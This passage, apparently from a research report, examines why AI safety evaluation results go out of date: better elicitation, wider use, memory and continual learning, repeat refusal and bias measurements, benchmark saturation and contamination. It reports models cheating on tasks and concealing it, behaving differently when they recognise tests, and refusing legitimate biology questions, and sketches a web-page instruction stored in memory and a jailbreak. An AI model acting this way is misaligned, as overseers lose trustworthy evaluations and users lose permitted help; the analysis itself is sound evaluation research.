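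A later cybersecurity result shows the effect more directly in a single model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

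Evaluators can now also raise a model's scores by letting it work for longer. In 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how performance changes with the token budget, the amount of text a model may process on a task. It reported each result as an 80% time horizon, which is how long a cyber task can take a skilled human before the model's success rate falls below 80%. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the current frontier, the same increase raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure may involve some extrapolation, because AISI says elsewhere that its longest cyber task takes 12 hours.

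The gains depend on the task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues explain that models in the cyber tests could also see when they had succeeded, which helps a model decide whether to keep trying. A real attacker often gets such feedback, because a break-in either works or doesn't, but someone designing a new chemical may not.

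Elicitation can also improve as tokens get cheaper, since AISI points out that a budget that is prohibitively expensive today may become affordable. A small-budget test that was realistic when an evaluator ran it would then understate what ordinary users can get from the same weights.

### New users and wider use

People may also start using an unchanged system for purposes that the evaluator didn't test. Dutta and Kandala (2026), in *Mental Health AI Safety Claims Must Preserve Temporal Evidence*, cite a survey in which nearly one in eight US adolescents and young adults used AI chatbots for mental health advice. A chatbot that a company tested mainly on office work and fraud requests could gain many such users without being updated. Barnett and Thiergart make a related point about test questions. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about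 as well on further questions from that set, but it may do better or worse on real tasks, which don't come from that set.

Wider use increases the number of harmful answers even if new users behave like the old ones. A service that gives one harmful answer per 50,000 queries produces about 20 a day at one million daily queries and about 1,000 a day at 50 million. A regulator who accepted the first total might not accept the second, even though the rate is the same.

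More attempts also make rare failures likely to happen at least once. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a success rate of one in 1,000, ten attempts give a 1% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance. An evaluator who made ten attempts would probably have seen no successes.

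### "Cannot do X" and "does X in 2% of cases"

Improved elicitation mainly threatens *upper-bound claims*, such as "this model cannot break into a company network", while changes in use mainly threaten *rate claims*, such as "this model complies with 2% of harmful requests".

To see why, suppose a model's weights stay fixed. Its ability at a task is the highest success rate that anyone could get from it with the methods available at the time:

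ability at time *t* = maximum, over all methods available at *t*, of the success rate with that method

People find new methods for getting a model to perform a task and seldom lose old ones, so the best performance they can get from it can rise over time but will hardly ever fall, unless the provider restricts access. An evaluator tries only some of the methods, so a test gives a lower bound on the model's ability. A claim that the model can do something stays true as long as its weights don't change, but a single better method can refute a claim that it can't.

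Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's abilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether they have drawn out its best performance. They accept a weaker claim about misuse, which requires only that evaluators be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. An evaluator with expert staff and a large budget might reasonably claim that amateurs can't currently get a model to perform a particular task. But that claim depends on the gap between evaluator and attacker, which narrows as good methods spread and prices fall. It also doesn't cover a misaligned system acting on its own, which might use abilities that human evaluators never found.

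A rate depends on the mix of requests, as the fraud and weapons example showed, so a change in use can raise or lower it. A new jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get around refusals) immediately shows that an upper bound was wrong, but it changes the rate in actual use only when people start sending it. An evaluator therefore updates an upper bound by testing with the newest methods and a rate by sampling current requests.

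Iacono proposes a similar division. He treats claims about what AI can or cannot do as highly sensitive to new models and testing set-ups, and claims about refusals and other deployed behaviour as highly sensitive to changes in the product, access route or policy. His list leaves out changes in users, which can alter a refusal rate even when the product stays the same. He presents the division as an aid to reporting and hasn't validated it as a guide to when results go out of date.

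### Memory and learning during deployment

Many systems now keep notes about a user or retrieve documents from earlier sessions, and add this material to the model's input. The weights stay fixed, but two people who have used the same version for six months may have quite different systems, and a test on a new account represents neither. *Beyond Component Testing* lists memory, updates and changing workflows among the reasons an agent's behaviour can drift. Deleting the memory restores the state that the evaluator tested if nothing else has changed.

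*Continual learning* would make the problem harder, because the model's weights would change during use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) starts from current practice, in which developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it. Freezing ensures that the evaluated model, *M*, is the one people use, at least until the next update. If the model kept learning from its users, evaluators would test *M*, but people would use *M*′, then *M*″, and so on. The report on *M* could be accurate and still describe a model that nobody uses any more.

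The Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary programming assistant called CodeBot, which refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, some users object to its refusals and say they are security professionals, and many of them are. If CodeBot learns from whatever satisfies users, it learns that people who object usually have good reasons, and it gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it or decided to change its policy. Learning could also overwrite safety training directly, because the same weights hold both the model's skills and its habit of refusing.

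Testing more often would only partly help. A model that learns from every interaction also learns from tests, and it might start to behave more cautiously in conversations that resemble tests. A developer could avoid this by copying the weights each night and testing the copy with learning switched off. But each result would apply only to that night's weights, which would change again as people used the model the next day. It would also be unclear when the model had become a new version. If a test found a harmful pattern, the developer would have no reliable way to remove it from the weights, whereas developers can delete a harmful document from a retrieval system.

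CodeBot's decline is a thought experiment, and the Initiative gives no measurements of how fast it would happen. In January 2026, the Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably some way off. For now, systems more often change during use because of memory and retrieval.

### An example with unchanged weights

Suppose a provider tests a chatbot in June. In July, without retraining the model, the provider adds a browser that can open web pages and submit forms, and a memory that keeps notes on each user for months. The table shows what happens to five hypothetical results from June.

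| June result | Does it hold for the July product? |
|---|---|
| The model can write a convincing phishing email | Yes, as a statement about what the weights can do |
| It complied with 20 of 1,000 harmful requests (2%) | Only where neither feature is in use |
| It could not complete any of 50 multi-step frauds | Unknown, because the browser can carry out steps that were impossible before |
| It never revealed details from a user's earlier conversations | Unknown, because it previously had no access to them |
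| None of 500 single answers encouraged emotional dependence | Only for single answers without the new features, not for months of conversation |

The 2% rate no longer covers the whole product because notes and web pages become part of the model's input. A note that the user works in fraud prevention might make the model more willing to answer questions about fraud. Notes about earlier abuse could instead lower the rate by making the model more cautious.

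The chatbot passed the privacy test in June because it had no stored conversations to reveal. The result was correct, but it did not show how reliably the model would keep such conversations private if it had access to them.

The last result fails for a reason that Dutta and Kandala set out formally. Let τ and τ′ be two histories of interaction, φ the summary that an evaluator records, and *S* whether a history is safe. If

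φ(τ) = φ(τ′) but *S*(τ) ≠ *S*(τ′)

then no method of scoring the summary can tell the safe history from the unsafe one. Reassuring an anxious user once may be harmless, while giving the same reassurance every evening for three months may create dependence. If the evaluator records only the average score of single answers, the two histories can look identical, and a larger sample of single answers won't separate them.

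Capturing such patterns with a measure is harder in practice. Dutta and Kandala tested a measure of how the client's language changed over time on 131 counselling conversations, 21 of which experts had rated as low quality. It flagged 7 of the 21, while scoring individual turns flagged 19, including all of those 7. The language measure raised fewer false alarms, flagging 13 of the 110 good conversations, compared with 55 for turn scoring.

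The provider in the example would also need to test the browser and the memory together. A malicious web page could contain an instruction that the chatbot saves as a note and follows weeks later in another conversation. Testing either feature alone would miss this attack, because the chatbot needs the browser to read the page and the memory to carry the instruction into the later conversation.

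## How much did results differ when the same AI services were measured again?

When researchers repeated a test on the same AI service, the result sometimes barely changed over a year and sometimes reversed within two months. Some of that variation is noise, because a model can give different answers to the same question on the same day. To separate noise from real change, an evaluator needs to know how much two runs of an unchanged system would differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls comparing two such runs a null test. Its review of earlier studies of deployed models found none that reported how small a change it could have detected.

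### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. OpenAI offered both versions by date, so the study measured how much successive versions differed and doesn't show whether a fixed version changed.

One set contained 100 sensitive questions that a chatbot should not answer directly. The March version of GPT-4 answered 21 of them and the June version answered 5, while GPT-3.5's count rose from 2 to 8. GPT-4's fall is unlikely to be due to chance, because a gap that large would appear in fewer than 1% of such comparisons if the true rate had stayed the same. A gap as large as GPT-3.5's would appear in about 10%, so its rise may be noise.

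Chen and colleagues then added a popular jailbreak to each question that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot. GPT-4's answer rate fell from 78% to 31%, but GPT-3.5's fell only from 100% to 96%. The plain questions alone would have made GPT-3.5 look like the safer model in March.

As a rough null test, the study gave a 1,506-question opinion survey twice to both the March and June versions of GPT-3.5. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, far more than rerunning either version did. GPT-4 changed differently, giving an opinion on 97.6% of the questions in March and 22.1% in June.

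The result that drew the most attention was that GPT-4 had apparently become much worse at recognising prime numbers. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that all 500 numbers in the first version of the study were prime. In its own test of 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so a change in the model's default guess had looked like a lost ability. The article also made a similar complaint about the programming test, which counted code as a failure if the model put any extra text around it.

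Chen and colleagues later revised both tests. After they removed the extra text, GPT-4's success rate on the programming problems rose from 52% to 70% between March and June. Without that step, it had fallen from 52% to 10%. The critics were only partly right about primes, because GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1% on the revised test, which had equal numbers of primes and composites.

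The choice of composite numbers probably explains the disagreement. The critics left out every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in the range, about 19 in 20 of which have such a factor. The March version usually worked through the steps, which is enough to show that a number is even. The June version gave only an answer, even though the prompt asked for reasoning. So it lost accuracy on easy numbers because its way of answering had changed, and a different prompt might have restored that accuracy.

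This objection matters less for refusal rates because they describe behaviour. If the model's behaviour changes, the quantity of interest has changed too. But a fall in the rate of harmful answers doesn't show that the model has lost the ability to give them.

Comparing results from only two dates also hides when a change happened. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT over several months and found notable changes from March to April and from June to July, with little change in between. On a test of recognising emotions in text, ChatGPT's score rose from 24.90% in June to 28.88% in July, then fell to 25.10% by September. Testing only in June and September would have shown almost no change.

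### Refusals in 2025 and 2026

More recent repeat measurements show refusals changing in both directions. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave the same 141 biology prompts to three successive versions of Anthropic's Opus, five times each. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were almost identical. In 703 matched trials, each version refused three times when the other answered. Opus 4.7 then refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and no prompts changed in the other direction. The additional refusals were of legitimate research questions, and Opus 4.7 was no better at refusing harmful ones. Retesting after the first update would have given an evaluator little reason to expect the second result.

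*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer models on prompts that could elicit harm. The newer Claude and GPT models refused less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused slightly more. These results don't conflict with those of *RefusalBench*, which used different prompts, but "Claude has become more cautious" is too broad a conclusion to draw from either study. *Alignment Drift* also rated answers for harmfulness and put refusals in the lowest category, so a model that refuses less can get a higher average harm score even if the answers it does write are no more harmful.

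*Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) reports an accidental repeat measurement, made during a study of whether AI models can estimate a speaker's age from a recording. In May 2026, partway through data collection, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o Audio Preview with a model called gpt-audio. On identical clips, the old model had refused to say whether the speaker was over 13 in 94.0% of attempts, and over 18 in 96.4%. The new model refused in all 924 attempts at each question.

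When the researchers simply asked how old the speaker was, the new model replied without refusing in 34.5% of attempts, compared with 19.0% for the old model. None of these replies from the new model gave an age. They all asked for the clip that the researchers had already sent, and the team could not rule out a technical fault that kept the audio from reaching the model. Counting these replies as answers would have suggested that the new model was more willing to help, when the test itself may have stopped working.

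*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports the sharpest reversal under a single API name. The researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, by grading 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user expressed conspiracy theories or showed signs of psychosis. Harmful behaviour included flattery and reinforcing delusions, and helpful behaviour included pushing back and suggesting outside help. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour in one test, and the reverse was true in the other.

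The two tests may have been run on different models, because OpenAI can point the name gpt-5-chat-latest at newer versions. The earlier figures also came from a separate run of SpiralBench, the benchmark whose software the team adapted, so a difference in procedure could explain part of the reversal.

Other reported changes are too small to distinguish from noise. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs, and later in 3 of 20. The paper treats this as a decline in refusals, but a gap at least that large would appear about 45% of the time if the true rate had stayed the same. Within a single batch, the same version refused in some runs and returned a score in others, although the researchers had set its randomness to zero.

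A repeat measurement that finds no change can also be misleading. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked the same as after training on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights showed a steady shift towards self-interested behaviour and compliance with harmful requests. Two tests at the default setting, with reasoning on, would have agreed, and both would have missed a change that appears when a customer turns reasoning off to save money. Kaplan induced the change deliberately in a small model, so it is unknown how often this happens in commercial services.

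### Three successes in ten, then six in ten

The noise problem also affects tests of dangerous abilities, which are often too expensive to run many times. AISI's "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer checkpoint of the model completed it in 6 of 10 runs.

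The success rate doubled, but ten runs of each checkpoint can't show that the underlying ability changed. Suppose the two checkpoints were equally good. Nine of the 20 runs succeeded, and a Fisher exact test calculates how often those nine successes would split at least as unevenly as three and six if they fell at random into two groups of ten. The probability that the older checkpoint gets three or fewer is

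[C(10,3) × C(10,6) + C(10,2) × C(10,7) + C(10,1) × C(10,8) + C(10,0) × C(10,9)] / C(20,9) = 31,060 / 167,960 ≈ 0.185

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided result is p ≈ 0.37. More than a third of such comparisons would show a gap this large with no real change at all.

The newer checkpoint would have had to succeed in nine of its ten runs for the test to give a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would need more than 40 runs of each checkpoint.

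Other evidence also suggests that the newer checkpoint was stronger. It finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, while the older one had never finished it. If the older checkpoint also had ten attempts, that comparison alone gives p ≈ 0.21. The research organisation Epoch AI describes the later version as much stronger and the early one as very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, although it relies partly on AISI's tests. The improvement is probably real, but we can't safely conclude from the increase from three to six that the newer checkpoint was twice as capable.

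### The start-up audit

Facchini's audit of start-up funding decisions has far more data, with 248,400 calls. Facchini repeated most of the 2026 measurements after five weeks, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary over a short period.

The founder profiles combined 36 names, chosen to signal gender and one of six origins, with six universities. Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua counted as elite, and the University of Utah, the University of Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology as non-elite. Each model judged all 216 combinations 25 times, or 5,400 calls per model in each run. The runs took place on 14 September 2025, on 14 September 2026 and on 18 and 19 October 2026.

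Facchini reports the elite premium in the amount invested as Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average amount for elite founders − average amount for other founders) / standard deviation of the amounts

A *d* of 0.2 is small by convention. The table shows the premium in the 16 runs that used the original pitch, counting unfunded founders as receiving zero.

| Provider | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
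|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Google | 0.42 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0.41 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 0.61 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 (V3.1) | 0.77 (V4 Pro) | 0.84 (V4 Pro) |
| Mistral | 0.23 (Large 2411) | 0.51 (Large 2512) | 0.57 (Large 2512) |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 0.71 | 0.88 |

GPT-4.1's premium shrank to about four fifths of its earlier size, although the model name stayed the same. The strength of the evidence for that fall depends on what counts as an independent observation. If every call counts separately, the fall of 0.10 has a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.17 and a p-value of 0.029 after correction for testing nine effects at once. But the 5,400 calls share only 36 names, and the models treated some names differently from others. When Facchini used the name as the unit of analysis, the corrected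 p-value rose to 0.585.

None of the nine effects shows a significant change under the stricter test, including the premium for French names, which dropped from 0.30 to zero. A joint test of all nine does show a change (F(9, 35) = 3.29, p = 0.005). The overall pattern of the model's preferences had therefore changed, but the data aren't enough to identify with confidence which preferences were responsible.

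The October repeat supports this, since the elite premium moved by only about 0.01 over five weeks, a tenth of the one-year change. But the one-year change for female founders and for founders with Latinx or Kurdish names was less than twice the five-week change, so it may be ordinary variation.

Facchini kept the prompt files from both years, and they are identical, so a changed prompt can't be the cause. That leaves version drift or a silent substitution. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) provides a little evidence on how often providers change what they serve under the same model name. It monitored 189 model endpoints every hour for more than four months, recording the probabilities that a model assigned to a single next word or word fragment. These probabilities can shift even when the visible answer doesn't.

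For nine of the ten providers, the study lists 37 likely changes in about 43 endpoint-years of monitoring, or a little under one change per endpoint per year. The rate varied from 2.2 a year at the hosting company Fireworks to zero across OpenAI's 19 endpoints. That makes a change to GPT-4.1 somewhat surprising, though it could have changed outside the four months of monitoring. The method can't show whether a change affected anything that matters for safety.

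### Successor models and other pitches

Facchini's second study compared each of the four 2025 models with its provider's later model. A joint test of the nine effects found a difference in every pair (p = 0.005 for Google and below 0.001 for the others). He tested both OpenAI models on the same day, but for the other three providers the two runs were a year apart, so those comparisons also reflect anything else that changed in that time.

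In DeepSeek's newer model, the bias toward elite founders shifted from how much money founders got to whether they got any. Among funded founders, the elite advantage shrank from about 30,400 euros to 9,400, but the gap in the chance of getting any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. When unfunded founders are counted as zero, the overall advantage more than doubled, from 31,421 to 75,055 euros. This is the only change in the elite advantage between an old and a new model that remains statistically significant after correction for all the tests in the study (p = 0.036).

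For Mistral, whether the bias appears to have grown depends on the unit. The gap in euros fell slightly, from 24,084 to 19,691, which is not a detectable change, but *d* more than doubled, from 0.23 to 0.51. *d* rose because it divides the gap by the standard deviation of the amounts, which fell from 106,000 euros to 39,000 in the newer model.

Some models' results changed more in five weeks than GPT-4.1's did in a year. Claude Fable 5.1 kept the same name and settings between September and October 2026, yet its elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and the gap in euros nearly doubled. That change passes the stricter, name-level test (corrected p = 0.009). GPT-5.6 Sol's premium halved, but it had also swung from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run, so Facchini reads the fall as instability. Because he remeasured each model only once, he can't say whether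 Claude's rise was a lasting change or unusually large noise.

In the third study, six models judged six pitches, including a bookkeeping tool, a physiotherapy app and a marketplace for second-hand children's clothes. The elite premium was positive and statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. A couple of combinations are close to the significance threshold, so Facchini puts the count at 32 to 34. He departed from his original analysis plan, but the planned analysis gives nearly the same count.

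The size of the premium was much less consistent than its direction. Leaving aside GPT-5.6 Sol, a model's largest premium was between 1.6 and 2.7 times its smallest, depending on the pitch. GPT-4.1's premium in 2025 was only about 1.3 times its premium a year later. Someone who repeated the audit with a different pitch could therefore have mistaken the effect of the pitch for a change in the model. (Every model saw the pitches in the same order, so some of the variation between pitches could be change during the run.)

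### How much notice providers gave

By September 2026, Facchini could no longer repeat the audit on three of the four original models. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and Together AI, a hosting company, had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the access route he had used. In October, OpenAI announced it would shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027. Facchini compared how much notice firms promise for generally available models with how much they gave.

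| Firm | Minimum notice in its documentation | Notice given for a model in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Mistral Large 2411) |
| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is known (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet (Claude Fable 5.1) |

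OpenAI and Mistral are the only two firms whose promised and actual notice could be compared, and both gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. Two cases are too few to show how often providers give less notice than they promise, but they do show that customers can't rely on the documented period, which providers can also change at any time. Even six months' notice would be too short for a New York employer, who may rely on a bias audit for up to a year.

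### Does the bias belong to the model or to the class?

Facchini explains his results with a theory of *evidence anchoring*, which asks where the measured property resides and who controls changes to the model. A property may belong to one model, like a flaw that no other model has, or to a whole class of models, perhaps because developers train them on similar data. Control may lie with the organisation that must answer for the system's decisions, or with an outside provider. The theory makes four claims about the case where the property belongs to the class and a provider controls the model:

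1. The property persists when the provider changes the model.
2. Evidence about one specific model expires when the provider changes or replaces it, whether or not the property persists.
3. Neither the organisation nor the regulator can see from the evidence or the model's responses when it has expired, and no provider has to announce it.
4. The organisation therefore ends up accounting for a model it doesn't control, with evidence about a model that may no longer be in use.

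The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs, so the first claim has good support on the premium's direction. But Facchini picked this premium as a test case partly because he expected to find it in every model, and he settled on the current version of the theory after collecting the data from the first two dates. A fairer test would start with a property whose persistence was in doubt. The weak results for GPT-5.6 Sol also make it unclear which models belong to the class, since a later generation could lose the premium altogether.

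Evidence for the second claim is uneven. New models differed from old ones, which is unsurprising given nine effects and thousands of calls. The more interesting case is a model that changes while its name stays the same, and the only evidence for that is the joint test on GPT-4.1 and Claude's five-week rise.

The third claim rests on Facchini's review of providers' public documents, which he coded alone with help from a language model. Private contracts with large customers may promise more notice than the public terms do. "Cannot see" is also too strong for product drift, which providers usually date on their websites. It fits version drift well, since the model identifier in Claude's responses stayed the same when its premium rose. The fourth claim is an argument from the other three and was not tested separately.

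These results all come from one simulated task and one of the four combinations of property and control. Whether they extend to safety measurements depends on the property being measured. A preference for famous universities probably comes from training data that all developers share, and nobody seems to have tried to remove it. Developers adjust refusals deliberately, and differently from one version to the next. GPT-4 became stricter in June 2023 while GPT-3.5 did not, and Opus 4.7 refused biology questions that Opus 4.6 had answered. If refusal rates are specific to individual models, auditing the whole class, as Facchini suggests, would not make an old figure reliable, because we would not know even whether the next change would raise or lower the rate.

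## How can a test stop measuring what it used to measure?

Repeating a test shows whether a system has changed only if the test still measures the same thing. A test can lose its validity within months even if nobody edits it. Questions that used to separate strong models from weak ones can become too easy or leak into training data. Models may start to recognise that they are being tested, or produce kinds of answers that the grader's designers didn't expect. The evaluator still gets a score in all of these cases, and that score can look normal.

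The best-documented example is the *time horizon* published by METR, a research non-profit that tests advanced AI models. In 2026, METR changed the tasks, software and statistics behind this measure, and warned that the measure had become unreliable for the strongest models.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has a length, which is how long it takes a skilled human. METR pays people to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed, or uses an expert's estimate if it has no usable times. For each model it then fits a curve relating success to length:

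log-odds of success = β × (log *h* − log *t*)

Here *t* is the task's length, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and the model has an even chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the curve predicts 50% success on tasks that take a human two hours. It does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours. One of the method's main authors corrected that misreading in a January note for METR (2026). He also thought that many people overstated the precision of the estimates.

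METR estimates *h* as a point on a fitted curve, so the value depends on which tasks METR chose, how it scored the attempts and what shape it assumed for the curve.

### When the hard tasks run out

A benchmark is *saturated* when it no longer separates the models that people want to compare. This can happen well below a perfect score, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies. The survey cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated. Age was a poor predictor of saturation, since the rate was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old. Safety tests can saturate too. If every new model refuses all 1,000 harmful requests in a test, the test can't show which model would give in to a more persistent user.

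In January 2026 METR introduced a suite of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. By February, METR (2026) called it "nearly saturated" in a progress report. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The model's horizon was "at least 16 hours", but according to The Decoder only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. Two models with that score could be equally capable or very different in ability.

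Running the five long tasks many more times would not help much, because a model tends to succeed at a given task every time or fail every time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that all runs had the same outcome for 83% of model-task pairs. If the runs had been independent, the expected figure would have been about 60%.

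With so few long tasks, the estimate for a strong model depends heavily on how METR analyses the data. In March, METR (2026) reported that it had just fixed a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty for steep slopes that had made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the strongest models' horizons came out too long. The fix reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours when METR first reported it and about 12.0 hours after the fix, although the model and its answers hadn't changed.

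METR's March note also reports that Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. The fitted curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten it and push the 50% point further out. The estimate for hard tasks therefore depended partly on performance on easy ones.

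Fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. The task lengths are also uncertain, because METR has human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimates the rest. About 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Correcting for this noise might reduce the strongest models' horizons by around 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Most of these alternatives stay inside the published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction, but many readers look only at the central estimate.

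Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption, which is that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They let the data determine the shape instead:

log-odds of success = α − β × *f*(log₂ *t*)

where α is the AI's ability and *f* converts human time into difficulty, in the same way for all 26 AIs in the data. The fitted *f* is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks that take a human half an hour were hardly more difficult for the AIs than tasks that take two minutes. An AI could therefore get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small improvement. Getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which is also a tenfold increase, took much more.

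The new estimates predicted success on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's accuracy measures. Most of the improvement was for AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest AIs, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points. However, the data contain no tasks longer than 30 hours. If *f* has another flat stretch beyond that length, horizons could jump without much gain in ability, and a straight-line model would not show this.

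### Leaked test items

*Contamination* occurs when test questions or their solutions get into a model's training data, so the model can answer from memory. Suppose a model can solve half of a benchmark's problems, and a tenth of the problems leak into the training data of its successor, which is no more capable. The successor solves all the leaked problems and half of the others, so its score rises from 50% to 55%. The risk of contamination grows as a test ages, because people have had more time to discuss and copy the questions.

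METR keeps most of its tasks private, so it can check whether the published ones distort a model's result. It has published statements and solutions for 34 of its 228 tasks, with a request not to train on them. Removing those 34 tasks changes the 50% time horizon by 5% to 10% for most models. For Opus 4.6, it reduces the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of this difference comes from RE-Bench, a group of five public tasks in machine-learning research. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of them, where Opus 4.5 had never succeeded. Either leaked solutions or a real improvement would produce this pattern. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in its own simple checks. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at similar optimisation tasks elsewhere. METR suspects that the result just reflects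 how far a few tasks can move the estimate. That seems the more likely explanation, although comparing public and private tasks can't prove it.

OpenAI found leaked problems and faulty scoring when it audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. This benchmark has 500 programming problems from real software projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. Frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or one in six of the benchmark.

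When models could solve only a third of the problems, these flaws mattered little, because the models would have failed many of the affected problems anyway. Near the top of the scale, the flaws account for a large share of the remaining failures. They also favor models that have memorized the original programmers' solutions from the leaks, since those solutions pass tests that may reject other correct ones. Further gains on the benchmark could therefore come partly from better memorization.

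One remedy is to keep writing new questions. Ulurmak and Kurban mention LiveBench, a benchmark that draws on recent sources to limit contamination. But each new set of questions is a new instrument, which may be harder or easier than the last.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. A single run can't show how fast awareness grows in other models. Researchers usually detect awareness by reading a model's written reasoning, so they miss any model that recognises a test without saying so.

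The effect on a safety score is easy to calculate if we know how the model behaves in each case. Let *a* be the share of test requests that the model recognises as tests. Then

measured rate = (1 − *a*) × rate when unaware + *a* × rate when aware

Suppose a model complies with 5% of the harmful requests it takes to be real and with none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 2% of the tests, its measured compliance rate is 4.9%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate is 4.0%, so the model appears about a fifth safer even though its behaviour towards real users is the same. At 90%, the measured rate would be 0.5%. The error can also go the other way, since a model might comply more often when it takes a scenario to be fictional.

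A model's awareness that it is being tested also makes good results harder to interpret. In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated on tasks, sometimes concealed its misbehaviour and often reasoned about the test environment (METR, 2026). METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, because this suggested OpenAI would notice anything worse. It said it could become more concerned if a later model showed far less of this behaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think a conventional pre-release test can distinguish hidden misbehaviour from real improvement, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

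### Scoring rules that no longer fit

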